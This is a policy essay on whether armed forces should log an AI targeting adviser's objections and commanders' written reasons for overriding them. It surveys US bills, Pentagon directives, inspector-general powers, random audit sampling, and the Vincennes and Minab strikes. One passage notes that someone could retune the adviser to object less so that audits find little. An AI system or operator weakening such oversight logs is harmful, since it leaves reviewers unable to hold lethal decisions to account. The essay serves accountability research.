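The US Army has a written procedure for disagreement within a staff. An officer who prepares a staff study, which is a formal recommendation to a commander, first sends it to the other staff sections it affects, and each can concur or nonconcur. The 2014 edition of the Army manual *FM 6-0*, which is no longer the latest, required a statement of nonconcurrence to identify specific points in the study, explain why they were wrong or unacceptable, and offer an alternative when possible.

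The officer in charge of the study then had to either change it or write a "consideration of nonconcurrence". The officer could change the study only if the analysis supported the change, and had to circulate it again if the final draft had already gone out. A consideration of nonconcurrence had to state the objector's reasons accurately, assess them objectively, and explain why the commander should reject them. The written objection and the officer's response went to the commander with the study, and the cover memo listed who disagreed.

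The reply comes from the officer who wrote the recommendation. The commander only has to mark the study "approved", "disapproved" or "see me". The procedure therefore guarantees that the commander gets both sides, but it leaves no record of why the commander chose one. Staff studies are also part of the Army's process for problems outside operational planning, so they aren't used to approve air strikes.

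Even so, an override form could borrow the requirement to state the objection fairly before rejecting it. A staff officer could draft that part, including the evidence, and leave the commander to write the final reason and sign. This would save the commander time, and officers already know the format. The commander should still have to write at least the last sentence, because otherwise he or she may sign the form without reading it.

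### Which choice needs a reason

A rule that requires reasons for only one of two choices makes the other choice easier. The Pentagon used this deliberately in autumn 2026, in a memorandum meant to speed up the use of counter-drone equipment. According to the announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer, officials who deny a request to use such equipment must document their reasons and send them to a joint task force. If they don't act on a request within 30 days, the person who made it notifies the office of the Secretary of War. The announcement doesn't mention a similar requirement to document reasons for approvals.

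An official who is unsure about a request therefore has a reason to approve it. The Pentagon may be right to want this, since approvals had been taking months and the memorandum doesn't change the rules for operating the equipment or remove the required safety and legal reviews. But the same design would be dangerous in a targeting system. If accepting a proposed strike took one click and declining it required a written paragraph, a tired commander would be more likely to attack.

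The override rule requires a written reason only when a commander proceeds against a warning. Some officers will object that this is biased, because people can also die when a target isn't struck. If a commander declines to hit a rocket launcher and it fires on a town that evening, a reviewer may reasonably want to know why the commander declined. Written reasons for declining would also help engineers, who otherwise can't tell whether commanders rejected a nomination because it was wrong or because they had no aircraft free.

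These are good arguments for collecting some information about declined strikes, but a general duty to justify them would be impractical. If Maven really can process 5,000 targets a day, and American forces struck about 340, commanders or their staffs would have had to explain more than 4,600 decisions not to strike. At one minute each, that would take over 75 hours a day. Most of the explanations would be that something else was more important.

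Requiring commanders to explain why they held fire would also make the software's recommendation the default, although nominating a target isn't supposed to settle whether to attack it. It would be better to offer an optional menu of reasons for declined strikes and have analysts interview staff about a small sample. The software might sometimes object to a cancellation, for instance because it would leave a launcher free to fire. The system should log that warning, but the commander shouldn't have to justify holding fire in writing. If troops had requested the strike, the usual inquiry into a refused request for support could use the log.

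### Whether a commander owes a machine an explanation

Some commanders will dislike having to explain their overrides in writing. They have legal authority to give orders and bear responsibility for them. Software has no rank and can't be punished, so having to explain an order to it seems to reverse the line of authority. The requirement may also weaken commanders in front of their staff, who might start to treat the software's view as needing no defence. The software would also control some of a commander's time, because its objections would determine when the commander has to stop and write.

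A commander who overrides an AI's objection owes the explanation to the reviewers, not to the AI. A pilot who ignores a ground-proximity alarm may have to explain this to accident investigators, but that does not make the pilot accountable to the alarm. Commanders already answer to superiors, courts and elected governments for the force they use. The Cove makes a similar point about Australian officers, who answer to Australian law and the Australian people even when an ally supplied the AI. A ministerial direction is also addressed to a subordinate who must obey it, but its most important readers are the auditor and Parliament.

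That reply deals with the complaint about rank better than the one about time. An adviser that objects constantly would take up a commander's day even if every justification went to a human reader. Commanders therefore need a way to report an adviser that wastes their time.

The form can also make clear that the commander doesn't answer to the software. It should ask for "reasons for proceeding" and name the office that may read them, rather than ask for a response to the adviser. The adviser shouldn't be able to grade the justification, require a better one or delay the order once the commander has signed, because any of those powers would give it authority over the commander.

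## Which rules require a record, and who may inspect it

If commanders owe reviewers an explanation, a rule must require the armed force to keep it and let the reviewers see it. As of early December 2026, no public rule in force in the United States, Britain, Australia or the European Union appears to require an armed force to keep either an AI adviser's objection or a commander's reason for overriding it. Several bills in the US Congress would require records of how AI helped to select a target, and a few of their clauses come close to requiring records of objections or the reasons for overriding them.

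### The Pentagon's directive and its gap

The main American rule is *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023. It requires weapons with autonomous functions to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Senior officials must review some of these weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires that the Pentagon's own specialists be able to audit a weapon's technology and data sources.

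These rules all concern weapons. In the warehouse case, an ordinary aircraft drops an ordinary bomb and the software that objected runs in a headquarters, so nothing in the directive requires anyone to keep the warning. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* says the directive also lacks specific testing procedures for AI.

President Trump ordered a rewrite of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update it. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. The rewrite may well loosen the rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an earlier order requiring AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models,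 which implied that the Pentagon would reconsider its past restraints. In the memorandum, Trump also asks for AI systems that respect the chain of command. An override log should meet that requirement, since the commander still makes the decision.

Trump ordered a second policy, due by the same date, on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, with "implementation and reporting requirements". A record-keeping rule is more likely to appear in this policy, because national security systems include the software that headquarters use to command forces. Officials could also put such a rule in the memorandum's classified annex, where the public would never see it. Trump cancelled the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on the same subject, along with guidance that had required agencies to keep yearly inventories of their high-impact uses of AI.

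No public rule requires a commander to record which AI model produced a warning against a strike, but the Pentagon already requires similar records in software development. Since 8 September its software teams have had to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test code, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The AI services they use must also let designated authorities audit and monitor that use.

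### What the bills in Congress would add

The most detailed clause is in the HALO Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 8 June. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), to use its full name, would require each system to keep records of:

- target selection data
- decision logic
- human operator actions, including the name of the commander who is accountable

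The records would have to be detailed enough for someone to check afterwards whether an attack followed the rules.

In the warehouse case, the image and its date would count as target selection data, and the commander's approval would probably count as an operator action. The objection might count as decision logic, but the bill doesn't define that term, and a contractor could reasonably take it to cover only how the software chose the target, not any warning against it. The commander's reasons would fall outside the list because they aren't actions.

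Another clause would require the system to report to operators, in real or near real time, on the quality and sufficiency of the data it relies on. Such a report would be much like the warehouse objection, since a three-year-old image is poor data for a strike tomorrow. However, the bill doesn't expressly require anyone to keep such a warning or respond to it.

The HALO Act also covers only weapon systems, including those that use AI to recommend targets or courses of action. Its drafters may therefore have had software like Maven in mind, but a Pentagon lawyer could argue that a planning tool in a headquarters isn't a weapon. Officials would have to confirm that a system has "secure logging" before fielding it, unless it is a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that a human has selected. Semi-autonomous weapons would still have to keep records, but nobody would have to verify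 beforehand that the log was secure. The bill requires "anti-tamper mechanisms" for all the systems it covers, but in Pentagon usage that phrase usually means features that stop an enemy from taking apart a captured weapon to copy it.

An override record also needs the name of the officer who received the warning and decided to proceed, and the bill may identify someone else. It defines the accountable commander as the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. For software that a whole regional command uses, that could be a four-star general who doesn't know about the warehouse. The Pentagon could even name one commander for an entire "class of engagements".

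The Senate Armed Services Committee included a shorter set of rules in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual defense policy bill. The Arms Control Association reports that most of the language comes from a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, and that the Republican majority accepted it. Systems would have to "maintain records of target selection data and logic". The draft also includes much of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, who wanted to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. Requiring a human to make the decision would not by itself require an explanation of it.

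The committee's draft would also create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House's version includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. An overridden warning doesn't fit easily into either. If an AI adviser correctly objects to a strike and the commander overrides it and bombs a school, the software has worked as intended, so staff looking for software faults might never record the case.

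Representative Don Beyer's *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would, for five years, require a commander or operator to verify each target with a second source that AI did not exclusively generate. It applies to any use of force involving an "artificial intelligence-enabled system", a phrase broad enough to include Maven. But the warehouse could pass this test, because a three-year-old satellite photograph is a source that AI didn't generate. The bill has no record-keeping clause, so an inspector might be unable to find out whether anyone had verified the target.

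Beyer's bill would require one report to Congress, within a year, on the Pentagon's procedures and on how far they had prevented or delayed the use of force. Congress would not necessarily learn how many mistakes the procedures had caught.

A small amendment to the HALO Act or the committee's draft would close most of the gap. Drafters could add to the list of records any warning the system gives against an attack and the commander's reasons for proceeding despite it. They would also have to state that the rule covers software that only advises.

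### Where the defense bill stands

None of these bills is law. The House passed its version of the defense bill on 22 July. An attempt to begin debate in the Senate had failed on 14 July, when Democrats objected to the war with Iran and the overall level of spending. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a compromise in September anyway, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Holland & Knight.

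On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune took the first procedural step towards a package that would fund the government beyond 11 December. Richman (2026) reports in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that the package might include the defense bill. Thune said the text might come out that weekend, so nobody outside the negotiations could yet tell whether the clause on target records had survived.

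Holland & Knight's list of the major disputes over the bill includes Iran, total spending and share buybacks by defense companies, but not AI, which is mildly encouraging for the clause. If the bill fails this month, any new attempt would be made in a Congress where Democrats, who wrote most of these AI proposals, control both chambers.

### Britain, Australia and the European Union

The British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, its main rules on AI, in November 2024. The rules cover defence AI in general, including software that only advises. Major parts of the ministry must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and project teams must assess and document a system's risks. These documents describe the system as a whole, so they could show an inspector how an AI adviser performed in tests, but not whether the adviser objected to the warehouse strike or why the commander disagreed.

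Australia's government-wide policy on the use of AI exempts the defence portfolio. *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, a 2021 report from Australian defence scientists, suggests that project teams ask how they will record an AI system's actions. Commanders don't have to follow its advice.

The EU's AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. In civilian use, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. If a system identifies people at a distance, such as by their faces, the log must include the input that produced a match and the identity of the people who verified it. The person overseeing a high-risk system must also be able to override its output, but doesn't have to record why. If an army buys software that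 also has a civilian version, the logging feature may already exist.

International talks are also about weapons. In November 2026, the members of a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" an accord on lethal autonomous weapons within two years, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 | Covers software that only advises? | Would it preserve the AI's objection? | Would it preserve the reason for an override? |
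|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, rewrite overdue | No | No | No |
| HALO Act | In committee | Arguable | Perhaps, as "decision logic" | No |
| Senate committee's defense bill | In negotiation | Unclear | Perhaps, as "logic" | No |
| House bill on checking targets | Proposed | Probably | No | No |
| Britain's JSP 936 | In force | Yes | No | No |
| Australia's government AI policy | In force, exempts defence | No | No | No |
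| EU AI Act | Excludes military systems | No | No | No |

### Who could read the records

The HALO Act would let "relevant personnel" of the Pentagon with the right clearance audit a system, which could mean an inspector general or the commander's own staff. In the United States, five parties could plausibly read the records.

| Reader | Answers to | Clearance and access | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|
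| Command inspector | The commander | Cleared and on the spot | Relies on the commander's orders |
| Service inspector general (Army, Navy or Air Force) | The service's civilian secretary and senior officer | Cleared, reaches units across the service | Relies on the secretary's authority |
| Pentagon inspector general | The defense secretary and Congress | Cleared, with a legal right to Pentagon records that the secretary can restrict | Can subpoena documents and outside witnesses |
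| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Congress | Cleared staff, with a legal right to most agency records | Can sue an agency for records, but can't force officials to testify |
| Congressional committees | Voters and party leaders | Members need no clearance, but depend on the Pentagon to hand records over | Can subpoena records and witnesses, and withhold money |

A command inspector could open a record within the hour, but works for the commander whose decisions the record describes, and so is a poor check on that commander. The inspector would be useful for spotting an AI adviser that objects to everything, because the commander also wants to know that.

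The GAO, which audits the government for Congress, is much more independent. The president can't dismiss its head, who serves a 15-year term. But the GAO mostly examines programmes and has little experience judging individual strikes. The president can also withhold some intelligence records from it, and either the president or the White House budget director can block it from suing for certain internal documents.

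Committees have the strongest tools, although they use them slowly and along party lines. Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, notes that the Senate's draft would restrict some officials' travel until they meet set objectives, which is an easy way to get an overdue report. A committee that wanted to know who had changed the adviser's settings might also ask the company that built the adviser. Banner and Backbone reports that an executive order from November 2026 requires federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress asks about their work. The company could still answer, but it would have to tell the White House about the question.

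The Pentagon inspector general is probably the best office to read individual records, because it has clearance, investigators and some independence from the chain of command. The GAO could check every year or two that the inspectors were reading them. Committees could receive the totals and the most serious cases.

### The secretary's power to stop an inquiry

The Pentagon inspector general is less free than most federal inspectors general. Under section 408 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, the defense secretary has authority, direction and control over the inspector general's work when it requires access to any of the following:

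- sensitive operational plans
- intelligence or counterintelligence matters
- other Pentagon units' ongoing criminal investigations related to national security
- anything else whose disclosure would seriously threaten national security

For such material, the secretary can forbid the inspector general to start, continue or finish an audit or investigation, to see the information, or to issue a subpoena. The secretary must first determine that this is necessary to preserve national security interests. The inspector general then has 30 days to notify the relevant committees of Congress, and the secretary has another 30 days to send them the reasons.

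Nearly every override record would contain an operational plan or intelligence, so this power could apply to almost the entire log. Congress might also wait 60 days for the secretary's reasons, which is longer than the 38 days in which American forces struck 13,000 targets in Iran.

The notice is still useful because a secretary who stops an inspector has to give reasons to outsiders, much as a commander would when overriding an objection. Congress will learn that the secretary stopped an inquiry unless the inspector general breaks the law by staying silent. But the statute sets no standard for the reasons, so a sentence about national security might be enough.

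A secretary can also obstruct an inquiry informally, for example by declining an interview, as Hegseth did in the Signal investigation. Such a refusal doesn't formally prohibit anything, so it wouldn't by itself start the 30-day clock. Fingerprints stored outside the force would help only partly, because a committee could use them to prove that the records existed but not to learn what was in them. Congress could reduce the problem by giving a committee's cleared staff their own right to read override records whenever the secretary uses the power.

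### The condition of the inspectors

On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including Robert Storch at the Pentagon. The law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, and Trump did not do so. In September 2025 a federal judge, Ana Reyes, ruled that the dismissals were unlawful but declined to reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give the notice and dismiss them again. An inspector general who reads override records would therefore have little protection against a president who dislikes the findings.

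The dismissals may have made other inspectors more cautious, but the Pentagon's office kept investigating. Under an acting head, it found in December 2025 that Hegseth had broken record-keeping rules. Its review of the Pentagon's work on civilian harm, a subject close to targeting, followed in May 2026.

Hegseth changed the complaint process while that office was investigating him. On 30 September 2025 he told generals and admirals that there would be no more anonymous complaints or repeat complainants. In memoranda he signed that day, he called for faster checks on whether a complaint is credible and for ways to manage people who complain repeatedly. Some of this is reasonable, since a baseless complaint can hold up an officer's career for months.

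A junior analyst who saw a commander ignore a good warning may now be less willing to report it. If so, an override log would matter more, because inspectors could use it to find the case without a complaint.

The GAO published a survey of Pentagon AI projects on 14 October 2026. It questioned ten officials, each involved in a different project, out of more than 300 such projects in the department. The tools included software that identifies targets and software that helps with tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, an NPR story, gives the main results:

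| Finding | Officials out of ten |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements weren't aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets | 4 |
| The official didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Most of the teams had also at least begun to follow the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and aren't binding. The third result is the most relevant to an override log, because officials who don't know whether anyone will monitor a system once it is in use may not have arranged for anyone to read its records.

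In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for the division that helps teams follow the tenets. By February 2026 it had filled three, and the GAO found that it was unlikely to fill the rest. The GAO recommended that the Pentagon address the understaffing and define more clearly what the office overseeing AI has to do. The Pentagon agreed but had done neither by 22 October, though that was only eight days after publication, so the delay means little so far. Three people could not also handle the override records of a whole war, so a new rule would need money for staff to read the records as well as for software.

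### Review after an incident or at random

The number of inspectors needed depends on which records they open. One inspector could skim the roughly 650 overrides imagined earlier for the Iran campaign in 54 hours. But checking one properly means finding the old image, confirming the satellite schedule and perhaps interviewing the scout. If that takes a working day, one inspector would need nearly three years to check all 650.

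Militaries usually open a file after something has gone wrong. This concentrates effort on strikes that have killed people, which their families and the public want explained. Incident reviews are also few enough that each can be thorough.

But somebody first has to find out about the incident. If a bomb kills a family in a district that no journalist or aid worker can reach, nobody inspects the record. Commanders who overrode a sound warning but happened to cause no harm also escape attention, although their next decision may be just as careless.

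Incident reviews also make the AI adviser look more accurate than it is. Suppose that one objection in four is correct, as in the earlier example, and that 20 of the 650 overrides lead to reported civilian deaths of the kind the adviser had warned about. An inspector who reads only those 20 files finds that the adviser was right every time and might conclude that commanders should always obey it. In a random sample of 60 overrides, the adviser would be right in about 15.

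Random sampling is good at detecting common faults. If a fraction *q* of overrides have an empty justification, the chance that a random sample of *n* overrides contains at least one of them is about 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With *q* at 5% and a sample of 60, the chance is about 95%. So if all 60 justifications are sound, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than one in twenty across the force are empty. If each override takes one inspector a day to check, four inspectors can check the sample in three weeks.

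The same sample is bad at finding a single disaster. Any particular override has only a 60 in 650 chance (about 9%) of being included, so the inspectors would probably miss the file on the school. They also couldn't learn much about one unit from it, because a battalion with ten overrides would have about one file in the sample.

Inspectors should review every override linked to a credible report of civilian harm, as well as a random sample of strikes each month. They could sample a larger share of strikes near homes and schools than in open desert, as long as they adjust for this when estimating rates for the whole force. The sample should include some strikes to which the AI adviser did not object. Otherwise, someone could retune the adviser to object less often, leaving inspectors with almost nothing to review.

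Inspectors must choose entries by a draw that nobody can predict or steer. They could wait until outside witnesses hold the month's fingerprints, then pick the entries using a random number that someone else publishes. Commanders would have signed their reasons before anyone knew which ones an inspector would read.

Congress should make the monthly sample a legal duty and require the inspector general to report a few totals to the committees, such as the number of overrides sampled and the number with empty reasons. A secretary could still halt the work under section 408, but the committees would notice that the month's figures were missing.

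## What a recorded objection proves about a commander

Suppose an inspector's monthly sample includes the warehouse strike. The file contains the AI adviser's objection about the three-year-old image and the commander's signed decision to proceed. A later report confirms that the bomb hit a school. To conclude that the commander ignored a clear warning, the inspector needs separate evidence for each of four claims: that the adviser gave the warning, that the commander saw it, that the commander understood it, and that proceeding was unreasonable.

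### Given, seen, understood, unreasonable

An inspector can most easily prove that the adviser gave the warning. This requires the full text of the objection and a checkpoint that outside witnesses received before the strike. Without a record, people can argue for months about whether a warning was given. On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a command post in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that a survivor, Major Stephen Ramsbottom, told Congress in November that Army leaders had been warned about the post's thin fortifications. The Army's investigators concluded that the military had made every effort to prevent deaths and injuries. A dated entry would at least show who received which warning, although people could still disagree about whether the leaders did enough.

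To prove that the commander saw the objection, the inspector needs the stored picture of the approval screen and evidence of who was sitting in front of it. A digital signature shows whose key approved the strike, but the commander may have given the key to an aide. Even a commander who was at the screen may not have looked at the objection. Reading a 120-word objection takes about 30 seconds, so a signature four seconds after it appeared suggests that the commander didn't read it.

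Understanding is harder to prove, and the best evidence is usually the commander's own words, such as a justification that correctly restates the problem with the image and explains why newer evidence matters more. Small Wars Journal's *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (2026) proposes two tests for AI recommendations that work equally well for warnings. The first is whether the operator can explain what information the system used, how it reached its result and where it tends to fail, and the second is whether the operator had enough time for a meaningful assessment. A commander who had only 90 seconds might pass the first test but fail the second. Training records matter too, because an officer who has never learned what the adviser can and can't detect may understand the wording of a warning but misjudge its importance.

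The inspector has to judge whether proceeding was unreasonable, and much of the evidence for that lies outside the override record. Besides reading the objection, the inspector has to find out what the target was worth, whether the strike could have waited, and what other checks were possible. A commander can also act unreasonably without seeing any warning, for example by telling the staff to switch the adviser off.

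### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The captain, Will Rogers, fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

Crew members told the Navy's investigators that the aircraft had been descending towards the ship and picking up speed. Some also remembered it sending an identification code used by military aircraft. Tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that the airliner had climbed steadily and had sent a civilian code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a major part. The crew expected an attack and seem to have interpreted the readings to match that expectation.

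Without the tapes, investigators would have had several sincere witnesses who agreed and were wrong. That is a strong argument for recording what a system displayed. But the tapes didn't establish what Rogers knew. The large displays in front of him didn't show whether an aircraft was climbing, so someone had to compare successive altitude figures on a smaller screen and tell him. He heard that the aircraft was descending.

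According to the inquiry, an officer warned Rogers that the contact was possibly a commercial aircraft, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Rogers apparently heard the warning, but the gesture doesn't show how much weight he gave it. Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently given the information he was using, the few minutes available and his belief that his ship was in danger. Whether or not that was too generous, the inquiry found that the crew's picture of the situation was badly wrong and still cleared the captain who relied on it.

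### Feasible precautions and what the commander knew

The law of armed conflict applies a similar test to a commander's conduct at the time of the decision. Article 57 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must also take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but accepts a general duty to take feasible precautions. Lyngaas notes in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that commanders have this responsibility whatever technology they use.

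An objection is relevant to this duty mainly because it can identify a precaution. If the warehouse objection lists a new image as a way to resolve the concern, the inspector can ask whether the commander could have obtained one in time. If a satellite was due to pass in an hour and the target wasn't moving, going ahead without the image would be hard to defend. In the good justification quoted earlier, the rockets were due to leave before the next pass, so the commander would have lost the target by waiting for the image.

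The commander shares responsibility for precautions with others. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue that this software is now used in identifying, selecting and nominating targets. If an analyst entered the wrong date for the image, the commander's final signature would not reliably show who failed.

Courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available at the time. The best-known precedent is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had homes across northern Norway destroyed in 1944 because he expected a Soviet pursuit that never came. An American tribunal at Nuremberg found that the destruction had not in fact been necessary, but acquitted him on that charge because the situation as it appeared to him could have justified it. It convicted him of other crimes.

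This rule protects honest mistakes, but it doesn't protect a commander who declines to look. Once the adviser's objection is on the screen, the age of the image is part of the available information. The same entry can also help the commander by proving that he or she considered the problem before the strike.

The legal effect also depends on what the warning is about. The warehouse objection concerned the building next door, so the main legal issues are precautions and proportionality, the rule against attacks expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. A warning that the target itself might be a school would have raised a more basic doubt about whether it was a military target at all. According to Just Security, when there is doubt about whether the enemy is using a normally civilian building for military action, attackers must presume that it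 isn't.

A breach of these rules isn't automatically a crime by the commander. According to Lawfare's analysis of the Minab strike, failing to take necessary measures, such as keeping no-strike lists current, could violate the law even if the attack was a mistake, but individuals may be guilty of a war crime if they were sufficiently reckless. Recklessness means going ahead despite being aware of a substantial risk, though lawyers disagree about which war crimes can be committed recklessly. A signed override may be the best available evidence that the commander was aware of a risk, but it doesn't prove the risk was substantial, because the adviser may also object to sound targets.

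### Why command responsibility is a different question

Commanders can also be criminally responsible for what their subordinates do. Article 86 of the same protocol holds superiors responsible for a subordinate's breach if they "knew, or had information" that should have enabled them to conclude that he was committing it or was about to, and didn't take all feasible measures within their power to prevent or punish it. The International Criminal Court's treaty has a broader test for military commanders that includes those who should have known.

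These words don't apply to an override, even if the commander read the objection and so "had information", because the doctrine covers a failure to control other people. The commander who ordered the warehouse strike made the decision personally, so a court would ask whether the order was a crime and whether the commander had the state of mind that the crime requires. Under the doctrine, it can be enough that a superior had information that should have raised the alarm. Applying that lower standard to the commander's own order would make almost any recorded objection proof of guilt.

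Command responsibility could also apply to the commander's superior. Suppose a colonel repeatedly orders unlawful attacks on homes, and a general receives a monthly summary of the colonel's overrides. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that information only has to put a superior on notice that further inquiry is needed, and the summary might do that. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the colonel's attacks were crimes, because overriding an AI adviser isn't a crime.

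### Why counting overrides proves little

If only a quarter of objections are correct, as in the earlier example of 1,000 nominations, a good commander should override many of them. Two commanders can also have the same number of overrides but differ in which objections they overrode. Suppose each receives 100 objections, of which 25 are correct, and overrides 75. One could have overridden only the 75 mistaken objections, while the other overrode all 25 correct ones and 50 of the mistaken ones.

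If a commander overrides *k* of *n* objections and *c* of the *n* are correct, the commander has overridden at least *k* − (*n* − *c*) correct objections, or zero if that is negative. For example, if 25 of 100 objections are correct, a commander who overrides 90 must have overridden at least 15 correct ones. If the commander overrides 75 or fewer, the count alone doesn't prove that any of the overridden objections were correct.

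Comparisons between commanders are less reliable when each has overridden only a few objections. Suppose 30 commanders each override ten objections, and each objection has a one-in-four chance of being correct. The chance that a given commander has overridden five or more correct objections is about 8%, so two or three of the 30 will probably look reckless through bad luck. A commander in a crowded city may also receive harder cases than one in the desert.

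A commander can reasonably override even a correct objection if the risk was small and the target was about to fire on a town. An inspector can use a high number of overrides to decide which files to open, but has to judge the commander on what those files contain.

### Judging the decision after the bomb has fallen

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, which psychologists call hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested this with a story about a city that could pay for a precaution against flooding. Of the participants who had to decide before any flood, 24% thought the precaution was worth taking. Of those told that the city had gone without it and then flooded, 57% judged the city negligent. Warning some participants against hindsight made no significant difference.

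A commander's memory can suffer from the same bias, which is one reason for the commander to sign the justification beforehand. The text records which evidence the commander cited, what he or she admitted not knowing, and why waiting seemed worse. A critic then can't claim that the commander was certain at 08:15, when nobody was.

The commander's written justification only partly corrects hindsight bias, because the reader still knows the result. A reader is likely to take "The scout could not see the building next door" as an honest caveat if the building was empty, but as an admission of fault if it was full of children. The justification also contains only what the commander chose to write, so it may leave out something any careful officer would have checked.

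Inspectors could reduce the remaining bias by reviewing each override in two stages. First, a reviewer who doesn't know the outcome would read the objection, what the screen showed and the justification, and write down whether proceeding seemed reasonable. Inspectors would open the damage report only after that. The reviewer should also receive files from harmless strikes, because someone who sees only disasters will guess the outcome. This should work for routine overrides, but probably not for a strike that has been in the news for months.

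### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guards naval compound.

Unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased investigation gave the fullest account of it in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They said that the site was still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility when staff fed it into Maven, although satellite images had shown changes there for almost a decade. It came out as a recommended target for the first day. Work on target lists took several minutes, down from hours. Hegseth had dismantled most of the Pentagon's civilian-harm units, cutting CENTCOM's team from ten people to one, and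 no one from these units reviewed the site before the strike.

The officials also said that some CENTCOM staff had relied too much on Maven's AI and had expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It isn't clear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. According to ABNA's *US senator calls for stronger human oversight of military AI*, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand said there was no reason to believe AI had been involved in targeting in Iran at all, but that she needed to know for certain.

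The officials and Palantir could both be right. Software that passes on an old classification may be working as designed, while its users wrongly assume it has checked the entry. Gillibrand's statement is harder to reconcile with the officials' account, which is more detailed and comes from people who worked on the investigation.

Official findings remain scarce. Hegseth said in March that the Pentagon would get to the truth and share it, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school*. In May the head of CENTCOM, Admiral Cooper, told Congress that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev (2026), *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*. By October top officials planned to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans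 to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. About nine months after the war began, the Pentagon had still not announced its results, according to the Iranian news agency ABNA's *How Did AI Fail Trump in His War Against Iran?*. A clause in the House's defense bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it, so the Pentagon could delay by not declaring the report complete.

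A United Nations fact-finding mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime, and that the United States had acted recklessly, "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" (quoted in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The White House called the Human Rights Council's work "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility (Gulf News, *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*).

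Nobody has reported that Maven or any other AI objected to the school as a target, so there was probably no override at Minab to record. The wider log of advice could still have helped, because it would have included an entry for every nomination.

| Question | What is public in early December 2026 | Could the log have answered it? |
|---|---|---|
| Did any software warn about the site? | No report of a warning | Yes |
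| Did the commander see how old the intelligence was? | Unknown | Yes, if the log stored the approval screen |
| Why did CENTCOM choose the building? | US officials cite an outdated classification, and the UN mission cites intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was there | Mostly, from the input data |
| Did the analyst's 2019 remark reach the decision-makers? | It was in a system with no link to the main database | Partly, by showing that it wasn't among the inputs |
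| Did staff think Maven had checked for old intelligence? | Unnamed officials say some did | Only with interviews |
| Why did nobody consult the civilian-harm team? | Officials cite staff cuts and a decision to leave it out | No |
| Was it reckless to proceed? | The UN mission says so, and Washington rejects its report | No, but the log would supply evidence |

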